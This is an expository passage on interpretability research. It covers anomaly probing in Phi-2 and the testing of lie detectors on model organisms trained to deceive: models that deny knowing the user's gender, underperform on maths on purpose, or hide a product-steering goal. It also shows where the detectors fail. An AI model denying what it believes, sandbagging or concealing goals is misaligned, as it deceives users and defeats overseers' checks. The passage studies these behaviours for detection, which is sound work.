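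## Detecting implausible endings in the layers of Phi-2

Researchers can also apply Kutas and Hillyard's contrast between sensible and senseless endings to a model's activations, without brain recordings. This is relevant to step 1 of the proposed test, which needs an ill-fitting word to produce a measurable difference inside a single model. *In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) applies the contrast to Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in 2023, to find the layer at which the activations begin to distinguish plausible sentences from implausible ones.

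### The experiment

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou generated 760 pairs of sentences from a list of occupations, each with a verb, suitable objects and unsuitable objects. Every sentence followed the template "The [subject] [location] [verb] [object]". The sentences in each pair differed only in the last word, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread" and "The baker near the school bakes sunlight".

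Phi-2 has 32 layers. For each sentence and layer, the researchers took the activations of all the tokens, tens of thousands of numbers in total, rescaled them and averaged them into a single number, μ. They then trained a logistic classifier for each layer, which estimates

P(implausible) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*μ + *b*)),

where training sets *w* and *b*. They also tried adding the median, the variance and two measures of the shape of the distribution, but none of these reliably improved on the mean. To test each classifier on new sentences, they divided the material into five parts, or folds, trained on four of them and tested on the fifth, then rotated until each fold had served as the test.

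The results are reported as AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen implausible sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen plausible one. For example, suppose three implausible sentences score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three plausible ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The implausible sentence scores higher in seven of the nine pairings, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

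For Phi-2, the AUC was above chance in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.723 in layer 22. This means that, given one sentence with a plausible ending and one with an implausible ending, the classifier at layer 22 ranked them correctly about 72% of the time.

To check that the result was not due to chance from testing 32 layers, the researchers used a cluster-based permutation test, a method common in EEG research. At each layer, they compared the five folds' AUCs with 0.5 using a *t*-test. Neighbouring layers with |*t*| above 2.78 formed a cluster, and the sum of their *t* values measured its strength. The researchers then randomly flipped the signs of the results 1,000 times and recorded the strongest cluster each time. Fewer than 1% of these clusters were stronger than the real one.

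That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Flipping the signs of five whole folds gives only 2⁵ = 32 combinations, too few for a p-value below 0.01. Flipping the signs separately at each layer gives many more, but it treats neighbouring layers as unrelated and so makes a long run of successful layers seem more surprising than it is.

### The spread of the activations

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also asked whether implausible sentences make the activations vary in more ways. For this they used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions account for most of the variation across a set of sentences. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular, uncorrelated directions (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix), then

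PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Here are three invented cases with the same total variance:

| Variance along three directions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 144/48 = 3 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 144/102 ≈ 1.4 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 144/144 = 1 |

In layers 1 to 6 of Phi-2, the participation ratio was higher for the implausible sentences, with the largest difference, 1.9 dimensions, at layer 5. The difference disappeared around layer 12 and then became slightly negative. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the network's activity first spreads over more directions while it integrates conflicting cues, and that the network then reaches a stable interpretation.

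The higher participation ratio for implausible sentences may only reflect more varied nouns, since the ratio describes a whole set of sentences. "Sunlight", "gravity", "molecules" and "unicorns" have less in common than the things that bakers, farmers and chefs produce. The difference was also largest in the early layers, where activations depend most on the individual words and where the classifier detected no implausibility. The researchers report no significance test for the difference.

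### What the mean activation might reflect

The classifier's only input was the mean activation, and its estimate either always rises or always falls as that number increases. It therefore ranks the sentences by mean activation, and the only thing it learns that affects the AUC is which end of the ranking is implausible. So the finding is that the mean activation of Phi-2's middle and later layers tends to differ between the two sets of sentences.

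That difference must arise in the activations for the final noun and the full stop. Phi-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations for "The baker near the school bakes" are the same whichever noun follows. Averaging over the whole sentence therefore dilutes the difference.

The number of tokens might matter too. Although all the sentences had the same number of words, some nouns split into more tokens than others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that many models have a few activations that are far larger than the rest, sometimes 100,000 times larger, and that stay largely constant whatever the input. In one model they appeared on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's activations can be hundreds or thousands of times those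 of other tokens. If Phi-2 has a constant of this kind, it will dominate the mean, and the mean will fall as the sentence gets longer. For example, a constant of 720 adds 90 to the mean of an eight-token sentence, but only 80 to the mean of a nine-token sentence. The classifier could then separate the sentences by length. The rescaling may have prevented this, if the researchers applied it to each activation separately.

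A more serious problem is that the implausible endings come from a separate set of nouns. Many of them name intangible things, such as sunlight, gravity, electricity and whispers, while plausible endings such as bread, murals, books and vegetables name physical objects. A classifier that detected only whether the last noun is tangible would do well without any information about what bakers bake.

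This also undermines the conclusion that the anomaly signal is absent from the first layers. A probe that used all the activations instead of their mean would probably score close to 100% even in the first layer, because the nouns are easy to identify there and the noun almost determines the answer. The low scores in the lower layers show only that the mean doesn't capture this information.

The same nouns and templates also recur across the folds, as Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou acknowledge. A classifier with one input can't memorise a list of nouns, but the repetition still makes the result look more certain than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the mean activation depended only on the noun. Then the number of independent observations would be the number of distinct nouns. When two groups of *m* and *n* independent observations do not really differ, their AUC varies around 0.5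 with a standard deviation of

√[(*m* + *n* + 1) / (12*mn*)].

With 760 sentences of each kind, the standard deviation of a chance AUC is 0.015, so an AUC of 0.723 would be 15 standard deviations above chance. With 20 nouns of each kind (an illustrative number), the standard deviation is 0.092, and the same AUC would be only 2.4 standard deviations above chance, even though it comes from the best of 32 layers. Because the classifier learns the direction of the difference from sentences with the same nouns, an accidental difference in either direction also pushes the AUC above 0.5. With 20 nouns of each kind, a typical layer would score about 0.57 even if it contained no information about plausibility.

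### Layers and milliseconds

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare the late rise in AUC with the timing of the N400, which follows some earlier brain responses to grammar. They are right to be cautious about this comparison, because every token goes through all 32 layers in the same order, however odd it is, so layer 22 doesn't correspond to any number of milliseconds. They suggest a comparison with brain recordings of people reading the same sentences, for instance by representational similarity analysis, which would be more informative.

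Even within the model, "layers 18 to 30" is not a reliable location for the effect. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* explains that a significant cluster-based permutation test shows that two conditions differ, but not precisely where or when. The statistic crossed a threshold at layer 18, and more data could have moved that boundary earlier. The result also comes from one small model and from sentences where the anomaly was always the last word.

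### Giving each noun both roles

N400 researchers have a standard remedy for differences between word sets, which is to use each word once as a fitting ending and once as an ill-fitting one. (The experiments in which children heard sentences with swapped endings worked this way.) Here is a set of four sentences for Phi-2, with the results of a classifier that uses only the last noun and labels "bread" as fitting and "poems" as ill-fitting:

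| Sentence | Does the ending fit? | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The baker near the school bakes bread. | yes | right |
| The baker near the school bakes poems. | no | right |
| The poet near the school writes poems. | yes | wrong |
| The poet near the school writes bread. | no | wrong |

Any rule based on the noun alone, including the classifier, gets 50%, because it has to give the same answer to both sentences that end in "bread". A rule based only on the words before the noun also gets 50%.

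This works for averages as well. Suppose a measurement is the sum of one part that depends on the noun and another that depends on the context:

measurement = *f*(noun) + *g*(context).

The two fitting sentences then add up to *f*(bread) + *g*(baker) + *f*(poems) + *g*(poet), and so do the two ill-fitting ones. Any remaining difference must come from the combination of noun and context.

All four sentences should go in the same fold. If three were in the training set and the fourth in the test set, a flexible probe that had memorised the nouns would tend to get the fourth wrong, and its score could fall below 50% even if the activations distinguished fitting endings from ill-fitting ones.

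A test of the concept of lying could use "lie" and "mistake" as the two words, placing each after a story about deceit and a story about an honest error. As in the N400 experiments, word association could affect the results. A probe could succeed on the four sentences above just because "bread" is more closely related to bakers than to poets. Ruling this out requires sentences that differ in meaning but contain the same words, or sentences in which the less plausible word is more closely related to the context.

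### Other models and other sentences

Phi-2 was not the first model in which researchers looked for anomalies layer by layer. In an early attempt, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, examined three models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 12 layers. They did not train a classifier on anomalies. Instead, they recorded the activations for 1,000 ordinary sentences and fitted a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions, to each layer. A token whose activations lay far from the centre counted as surprising at that layer. For a set of sentence pairs, they calculated

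surprisal gap = mean(*d*) / standard deviation(*d*),

where *d* is the anomalous sentence's total surprise minus the normal sentence's.

In RoBERTa, grammatical errors such as "The cats won't eating the food" generally produced a gap from layers 3 or 4. Clashes of meaning, such as cats that won't "bake" the food, mostly produced one only from about layer 9, though one set of semantic anomalies did so early. Sentences that were merely unlikely, such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", produced no gap at any layer. In BERT and XLNet, only grammatical errors produced a gap. The lower layers were mostly sensitive to how rare the words were, which is another reason to balance the nouns.

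RoBERTa's predictions nevertheless favored "defendants" over "sheriffs". When Li and colleagues hid the word and had the model predict it, the more plausible word got the higher probability in 94% of pairs of this kind, while the Gaussian measure was right in only 49%. Their measure missed a distinction that affected the model's output, and a null result from any single internal measure could mean that it missed one too.

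Trained probes found information about whether an event was likely, where the Gaussian measure had found nothing. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared sentences with the same words in a different order. Some described impossible events ("The laptop bought the teacher" against "The teacher bought the laptop") and others unlikely ones ("The boy tutored the nanny" against "The nanny tutored the boy"). The study tested five models, including BERT and RoBERTa. Linear probes on the later layers separated possible from impossible events almost perfectly. For likely and unlikely events, accuracy rose above chance at a later layer and generally stayed lower.

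The plausible and implausible sentences used the same words, but word order still gave a clue to which were plausible. When Kauf and colleagues trained a probe on active sentences and tested it on passive ones, such as "The laptop was bought by the teacher", it did much worse, and in the early layers it fell below chance. One likely reason is that active sentences starting with an inanimate object usually described impossible events, while passive ones usually described possible events. Training on both forms solved the problem, so the activations also contain information about plausibility that does not depend on word order. A concept test should therefore include sentence forms that the probe was not trained on.

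The best evidence for step 1 in newer models comes from Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, who studied models from four families with up to 13 billion parameters. Their sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with yesterday). For each two categories, they took the hidden states at the full stop, **r**₊ for a sentence of one kind and **r**₋ for its counterpart, and averaged the differences into a single direction:

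**v** = mean(**r**₊ − **r**₋).

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's hidden state had the larger product with **v**.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions also worked on sentences from other experiments, and overall they did at least as well as comparing the sentences' probabilities. The sentences included the same-word pairs about teachers and laptops, as well as pairs where the implausible ending is more closely related to the context. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the" was followed by "microscope" or "traveler". A microscope is more closely related to research but can't fund anything. Comparing probabilities gave systematically wrong answers on such pairs, while the directions classified them reliably. Results in smaller models were mixed.

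Lepori and colleagues found that they could distinguish inconceivable events from others in earlier layers than they could make finer distinctions, such as between improbable and impossible events. Most of the anomalies used to test Phi-2 are similarly blatant. The difference between a lie and an honest mistake is presumably subtler than the difference between the endings "ice" and "yesterday", so a layer that works well for detecting blatant nonsense may be the wrong one for testing concepts.

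None of this requires a dedicated anomaly detector inside the model. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026) looked for one for grammar. The study used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, to find features that were more active in ungrammatical sentences. Switching these off usually made ungrammatical sentences more probable, as expected, but it often affected correct sentences too. Across six models and 13 types of grammatical rule, the features met all three of the study's criteria for only one type, in GPT-2. Meaning could be different, but a researcher shouldn't assume that a model has a dedicated signal equivalent to the N400.

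### Random labels

Even with well-chosen sentences, a flexible probe can learn a task that has little to do with how the model organises its information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Their example was a probe that labels each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can only succeed at this by recognising the words and memorising their labels. They defined

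selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's success is much weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

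The check also affects comparisons between layers. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may exist because words are easier to identify there.

Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table can solve them, so they may be too unlike real language for a fair comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Control tasks remain in use, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents them as a check on probes.

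For Phi-2, a researcher could divide the nouns at random into two groups, label every sentence by its noun's group, and run the same analysis. Repeating this many times would show how high an AUC accidental differences between nouns can produce, which would replace the guess of 20 nouns per group in the calculation above. But a classifier that detected abstractness would still pass this check, because it would do well on the original labels and badly on random groups, which would each mix abstract and concrete nouns.

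### Untrained networks

The other general check is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where activity appeared to predict the photographs' emotional content.

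The paper describes a similar problem with probes. Its experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train probes to tell positive sentences from negative ones, first on BERT's activations and then on those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probe on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but it was not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful". When the task was labelling parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random networks.

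The comparison gives a p-value directly. With *B* untrained networks,

*p* = (1 + number of untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1).

Twenty untrained copies of Phi-2 are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048. The check needs no extra training, so it would take little compute. If the untrained copies also reached an AUC of around 0.72, the result would not depend on what Phi-2 had learned.

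A lower score for the untrained copies would be harder to interpret. Training on text teaches a model which nouns are abstract as well as which events are plausible, so a probe that detected only abstractness could also do better on the trained network. No comparison between networks can separate these two explanations using the current sentences, but sentences in which bakers bake poems and poets write bread would separate them.

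## Lie detectors tested on models shown to believe otherwise

Researchers can score an anomaly probe because they know which sentences are anomalous. A lie detector is harder to score because whether a false answer is a lie depends on what the model believes. Suppose a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green. The model may then be lying, may now believe the sky is green, or may be producing the sentence by rote. It gives the same answer in all three cases, but a lie detector should respond only to the first.

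To score a detector, researchers therefore need models that they have shown, by some other method, to disbelieve what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built a set of such models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They count a false statement as a lie if the model believes the statement is false when making it. This definition is broader than the one in the calendar story because it doesn't require an intention to mislead.

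### Training in a belief and checking for it

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen, a model with 27 billion parameters. They cover seven behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or getting maths questions wrong on purpose when the questions are in English. Two of the behaviours are "gender secrets", in which the model assumes that the user is a woman (in one) or a man (in the other) but denies knowing the user's gender.

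To make the female version, the researchers wrote a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation. The prompt said that the user is female and told the model to think about this whenever it was relevant but deny knowing it. The model answered a large set of questions with this prompt, and another model, GPT-5.5, made small edits to the answers. The researchers then trained the model on the edited transcripts with the prompt removed, so that it would behave the same way without it.

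One user asks the finished model to translate a few sentences into French, starting with "Yesterday I went to the bakery". In its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, the model identifies the user as female and chooses the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When a user asks whether it believes they are male or female, the model writes in its chain of thought that it knows but should deny it, then replies that it has no information about their gender.

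The first evidence for the belief is the model's reasoning, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning did not clearly show it. But the training transcripts contained similar reasoning, so the model could have learned to write it by rote. The second evidence comes from new tasks, unlike those in training, where the user's gender matters but nobody asks about it. In 78% of cases on average, the organisms made from the newer Qwen acted on the gender they had been trained to assume, compared with 60% for those made from the older one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths in words.

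Even a model that fully held the belief would score below 100%, because many of the tasks have good answers that don't depend on gender. The French example is better evidence for the female version than it would be for the male one, since translators who know nothing about a speaker often use masculine forms.

In the same tests, an older gender-secret model trained to assume a female user assumed a male one 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier model organisms from other researchers and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is poor at describing itself. Before any special training, it falsely reported having four hidden behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models.

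### Four detectors

The simplest of the four detectors is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, used as a judge. It read the conversation, including the chain of thought and the answer but not the system prompt, and rated from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the tested model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a detection.

The second detector uses only answer probabilities. After the suspect answer, the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with it, and calculate for each one

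*d* = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A logistic classifier learns which patterns in these 50 numbers tend to follow a lie.

The third is a contrast-pair probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. It learns from statements of fact that follow either an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive. The statements stop a few words before the end, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came first. To score a new answer of *T* tokens, the researchers average over the tokens:

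score = (1/*T*) Σ (**w** · **h**ₜ + *b*),

where **h**ₜ is the hidden state at token *t*.

The last detector, Did-You-Lie (DYL), is also a probe, but it reads the activations after a follow-up question. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and apply the probe to its "yes" or "no". The training examples include cases where the model was honest, lied and confessed, or lied and then denied it. A "no" can therefore follow either an honest answer or a lie, so the probe has to distinguish the two by something other than the word itself.

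For all the detectors except the judge, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. They report results mainly as balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of lies flagged + share of honest answers not flagged) / 2.

On a test set of 100 lies and 900 honest answers, a detector that never flags anything is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing. A detector that catches 60 of the lies and wrongly flags 9 honest answers has a balanced accuracy of (0.60 + 0.99)/2, or about 0.80.

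Small differences in how the threshold is set can change the results a great deal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers based on each answer's average score across its tokens, but the code calculated it from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, which means it flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

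### Prompted lies and trained lies

The first comparison used models that were told to lie or given an incentive to. Cooney and colleagues took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

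Part of the judge's improvement comes from having the models' written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 or more on most models, but between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning. Without that reasoning, the judge gets only a wrong answer to a trivia question, which could easily be an honest mistake.

The results were much worse for the model organisms, whose lying came from training. The table gives medians.

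| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Contrast-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The size of each drop depends on the prompted results used for comparison. For example, DYL's balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.93 and 0.88 for the two Qwen models alone.

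The contrast-pair probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was close to chance, but its AUC was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers. The low accuracy was largely due to the threshold for flagging an answer as a lie. For example, if the probe wrongly flagged 1% of the honest answers, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only 5% of the lies.

The judge did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. However, the judge reads the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. This result is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would do on a model whose chain of thought didn't reveal its beliefs.

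To find out whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender-secret instructions as a prompt. DYL reached 0.85 on this version, so training probably did cause its difficulty with the trained organisms. The other two detectors that don't read the reasoning were at or near chance even with the prompted model, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie at all.

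Lies that a model tells without being prompted may also be harder to detect. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated prompted lies from true answers with an AUC of 0.94 on a small Llama model and 0.98 on a large one. At its working threshold, however, it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in the small model and 2% in the large one.

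### Newer probes on the same organisms

Better probes recover much of the lost performance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that contradicted something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. On seven of the organisms from the AI Security Institute, its median AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for DYL.

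In that comparison the text still included the chain of thought, so the probe may have picked up traces of it. When the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the probe's median score over eight organisms was 0.91. The gender-secret models were harder than most, at 0.81 and 0.83, and the maths organism was hardest, at 0.63. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies.

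A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its probability of admitting to lying with its probability of denying it. This method also had a median AUC of 0.91, and it beat the probe on the gender-secret models, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.96. Training had taught these models to deny knowing the user's gender, but apparently had much less effect on how they assess their own denials.

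Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism themselves. When its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies having any hidden goal. When the prompt describes the user as a free customer, it behaves normally. The probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers but only 2% of the same kind of denial to free customers. The model may not have the goal when it talks to free customers, so the 2% may not be a failure of the probe, although a researcher who had established the goal only with enterprise customers and labelled every denial a lie would have counted it as one.

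The maths organism may be a similar case. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to underperform" rather than as underperforming. When the conversation included an example of the model deliberately getting a maths question wrong, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Evidence that a model holds a belief in one conversation therefore may not show that it holds the same belief in another.

### What a contrast pair contrasts

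Contrast-pair probes have the same weakness as the probe on Phi-2, which may have detected abstract nouns instead of implausible endings. Instructions to be honest and to deceive differ in more than whether the model's answer is true. For example, a model that tells the truth after being told to lie is disobeying, and its answer is also unlikely.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether lie detectors confuse disobedience with lying. They asked Llama 3.3 70B simple questions such as 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. DYL had an AUC of 0.14 and the contrast-pair probe 0.17, both far below chance, so both mostly treated disobedience as lying.

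They also had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. DYL's AUC was 0.90 when true answers came from an ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, but 0.33 when both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt. The flat-earther's false answers are arguably sincere, so a lie detector should ignore them, though Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model believes in its normal role. That argument could excuse DYL's result here, but not its result on the sums, where the model isn't playing a character.

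A probe trained partly on questions where the model was instructed to answer wrongly reached 0.98 under flat-earther-style prompts. So probes can improve once researchers know which confounds to remove.

The wording of an answer is another confound. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared lies and honest answers that all used the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies, because the model had shown that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. The researchers first tried directions in activation space that separate dishonest characters from honest ones. On Llama and Qwen, their three main directions did no better than random ones at separating the lies from the honest answers.

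They then built a direction from questions whose answers the model knew and questions that nobody could answer, and put the same denial after every question. This direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two of the four models they tested, and narrowly in a third. The design is close to what an N400-style test needs, because the denial's wording is constant and only its relation to the model's knowledge changes. But the two sets of questions differed in topic and form, and a classifier given only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time.

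### Proving a hidden belief

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their method is partly circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers must show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on lies that some method has exposed. If a model hid its belief in every conversation, in its reasoning and in its actions, they could not confidently include it in the test, even though a detector would be most useful for such a model.

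The problem is smaller if researchers use one kind of evidence to establish the belief and another to detect the lie. For example, the gender-secret model's belief shows in its French translation but not in the text of its denial. But a belief that shows in one kind of evidence may also be easier to detect in another, and nobody knows how much easier.

How serious this is depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope from a strong one. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be useful alongside other ways of auditing a model. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general could serve this purpose, as long as it flagged the right conversations. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about beliefs, such as a 95% probability that a model does not think it has a certain goal.

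They consider the strong hope well out of reach, and the newer probes don't change this. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be lying or honest when it denies a goal, and that a detector catches 40% of lies and flags 2% of honest denials. If the detector stays silent, the probability of a lie is

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38.

A clean result lowers the probability that the model is lying only from 50% to 38%. Lowering it to 5% would require a detector that catches about 95% of lies at the same false-alarm rate. Asking more questions may not help much, because a probe that misses one of a model's lies about a goal will probably miss others. The weak hope looks more reasonable, because this detector is 20 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest denial.

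### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Before these organisms existed, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argued that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive. The paper is mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal.

Much deceptive behaviour needs no strategy. A stick insect misleads predators with the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned only that whining leads to the garden. One test could be whether it gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably responding to the name as a trigger, without aiming to mislead her.

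Role-play also makes lie detectors harder to test, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They did not have this difficulty when the prompt told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. If Gemini believed the first prompt, it was mistaken about its identity but not lying.

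The organisms address some of these objections. Cooney and colleagues count any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, so they don't need to show that the model is lying strategically. The new tasks also make a simple reflex less likely, since one fixed response wouldn't suit both a French translation and a health question. But Smith and colleagues had already considered these remedies. If researchers use the chain of thought to label lies, they can't tell whether a detector picks up lies in general or only those the model has put into words. And since training acts directly on behaviour, researchers still have to show that it has also produced a belief. Role-play remains the hardest objection. A gender-secret model could be playing an assistant who knows that the user is female, and it would then translate and reason in the same way.

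The disagreement is partly about what a belief is. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this approach by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and using it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs. On this view, the distinction between a model that believes the user is female and one that consistently plays an assistant with that belief matters only if the two would behave differently in some situation.

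### When the model is sincere

Even a perfect lie detector could miss a mismatched concept. The model in the calendar example may be sincere when it says that a lie requires an intention to mislead. It is also sincere when it says that the woman with the calendar lied, because her statement counts as a lie under the concept it actually uses. The detector should flag neither statement, since the model doesn't believe either is false.

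The gender-secret model, by contrast, has a belief about a single fact and denies it. A mismatched concept need not involve any such belief. The calendar model may have no view, even a hidden one, that intent is irrelevant to lying. Its definition doesn't match a pattern in how it classifies many stories, and it may have no information about that pattern. A lie detector would have something to detect only if the model knew about the mismatch and concealed it.

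The pattern may also be incomplete. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who says they left their keycard at home. Their belief may not specify whether it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket. A model's concept of lying could similarly leave open whether honest mistakes count as lies, and its responses to stories about such mistakes might then vary with small changes in wording. A test that allows only two possible concepts would assign one of them to such a model anyway.

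The most transferable method from this research is using tasks that depend on a belief without asking about it. To test the concept of lying, a researcher could ask the model to write a performance review of the woman with the calendar and check whether the review accuses her of dishonesty. It could also help to train model organisms to have a known mismatch between how they define a concept and how they use it.

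## Changing a model's internal signal and watching what it says

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge indicates how far the car can go, but pushing the needle to "full" won't make it go any further. A language model's later layers may not use every pattern in the activations they receive. Some patterns are by-products of earlier steps, and others only tend to occur alongside whatever determines the answer.

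For stories like the one about the calendar, a probe might find a pattern that separates honest mistakes from deliberate deceptions. If that pattern doesn't influence when the model uses the word "lie", it would be wrong to conclude that the model's concept of lying takes intent into account. Researchers can test for that influence by changing only the pattern and checking whether the model's answers change.

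N400 researchers can rarely change the signal they study directly. They can choose which word a person reads and record the N400 that follows, but they can't isolate the neurons behind it or switch them off. Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb a patch of cortex, but they also disturb everything else the patch is doing. These limits are probably one reason the argument over retrieval and integration has lasted so long. A researcher with access to a language model's activations can overwrite any of them mid-calculation and let the model continue from there.

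### Adding and removing a direction

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space. Let **v** be that direction, scaled to a length of 1. The amount of the property in a hidden state **h** is then the product **v** · **h**. To add more of the property, which researchers call steering, they choose a strength α and replace the hidden state with

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

To remove the property, they subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along **v**:

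**h**′ = **h** − (**v** · **h**) **v**.

Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, with **h** = (2, 1) and **v** = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Removal subtracts 2**v**, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. Adding **v** to the original **h** with a strength of 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which has a score of 5.

Whether the answer changes depends on how the later layers use these numbers. Suppose they base the answer on the product of the hidden state and another vector **u**. The table shows the result for two choices of **u**.

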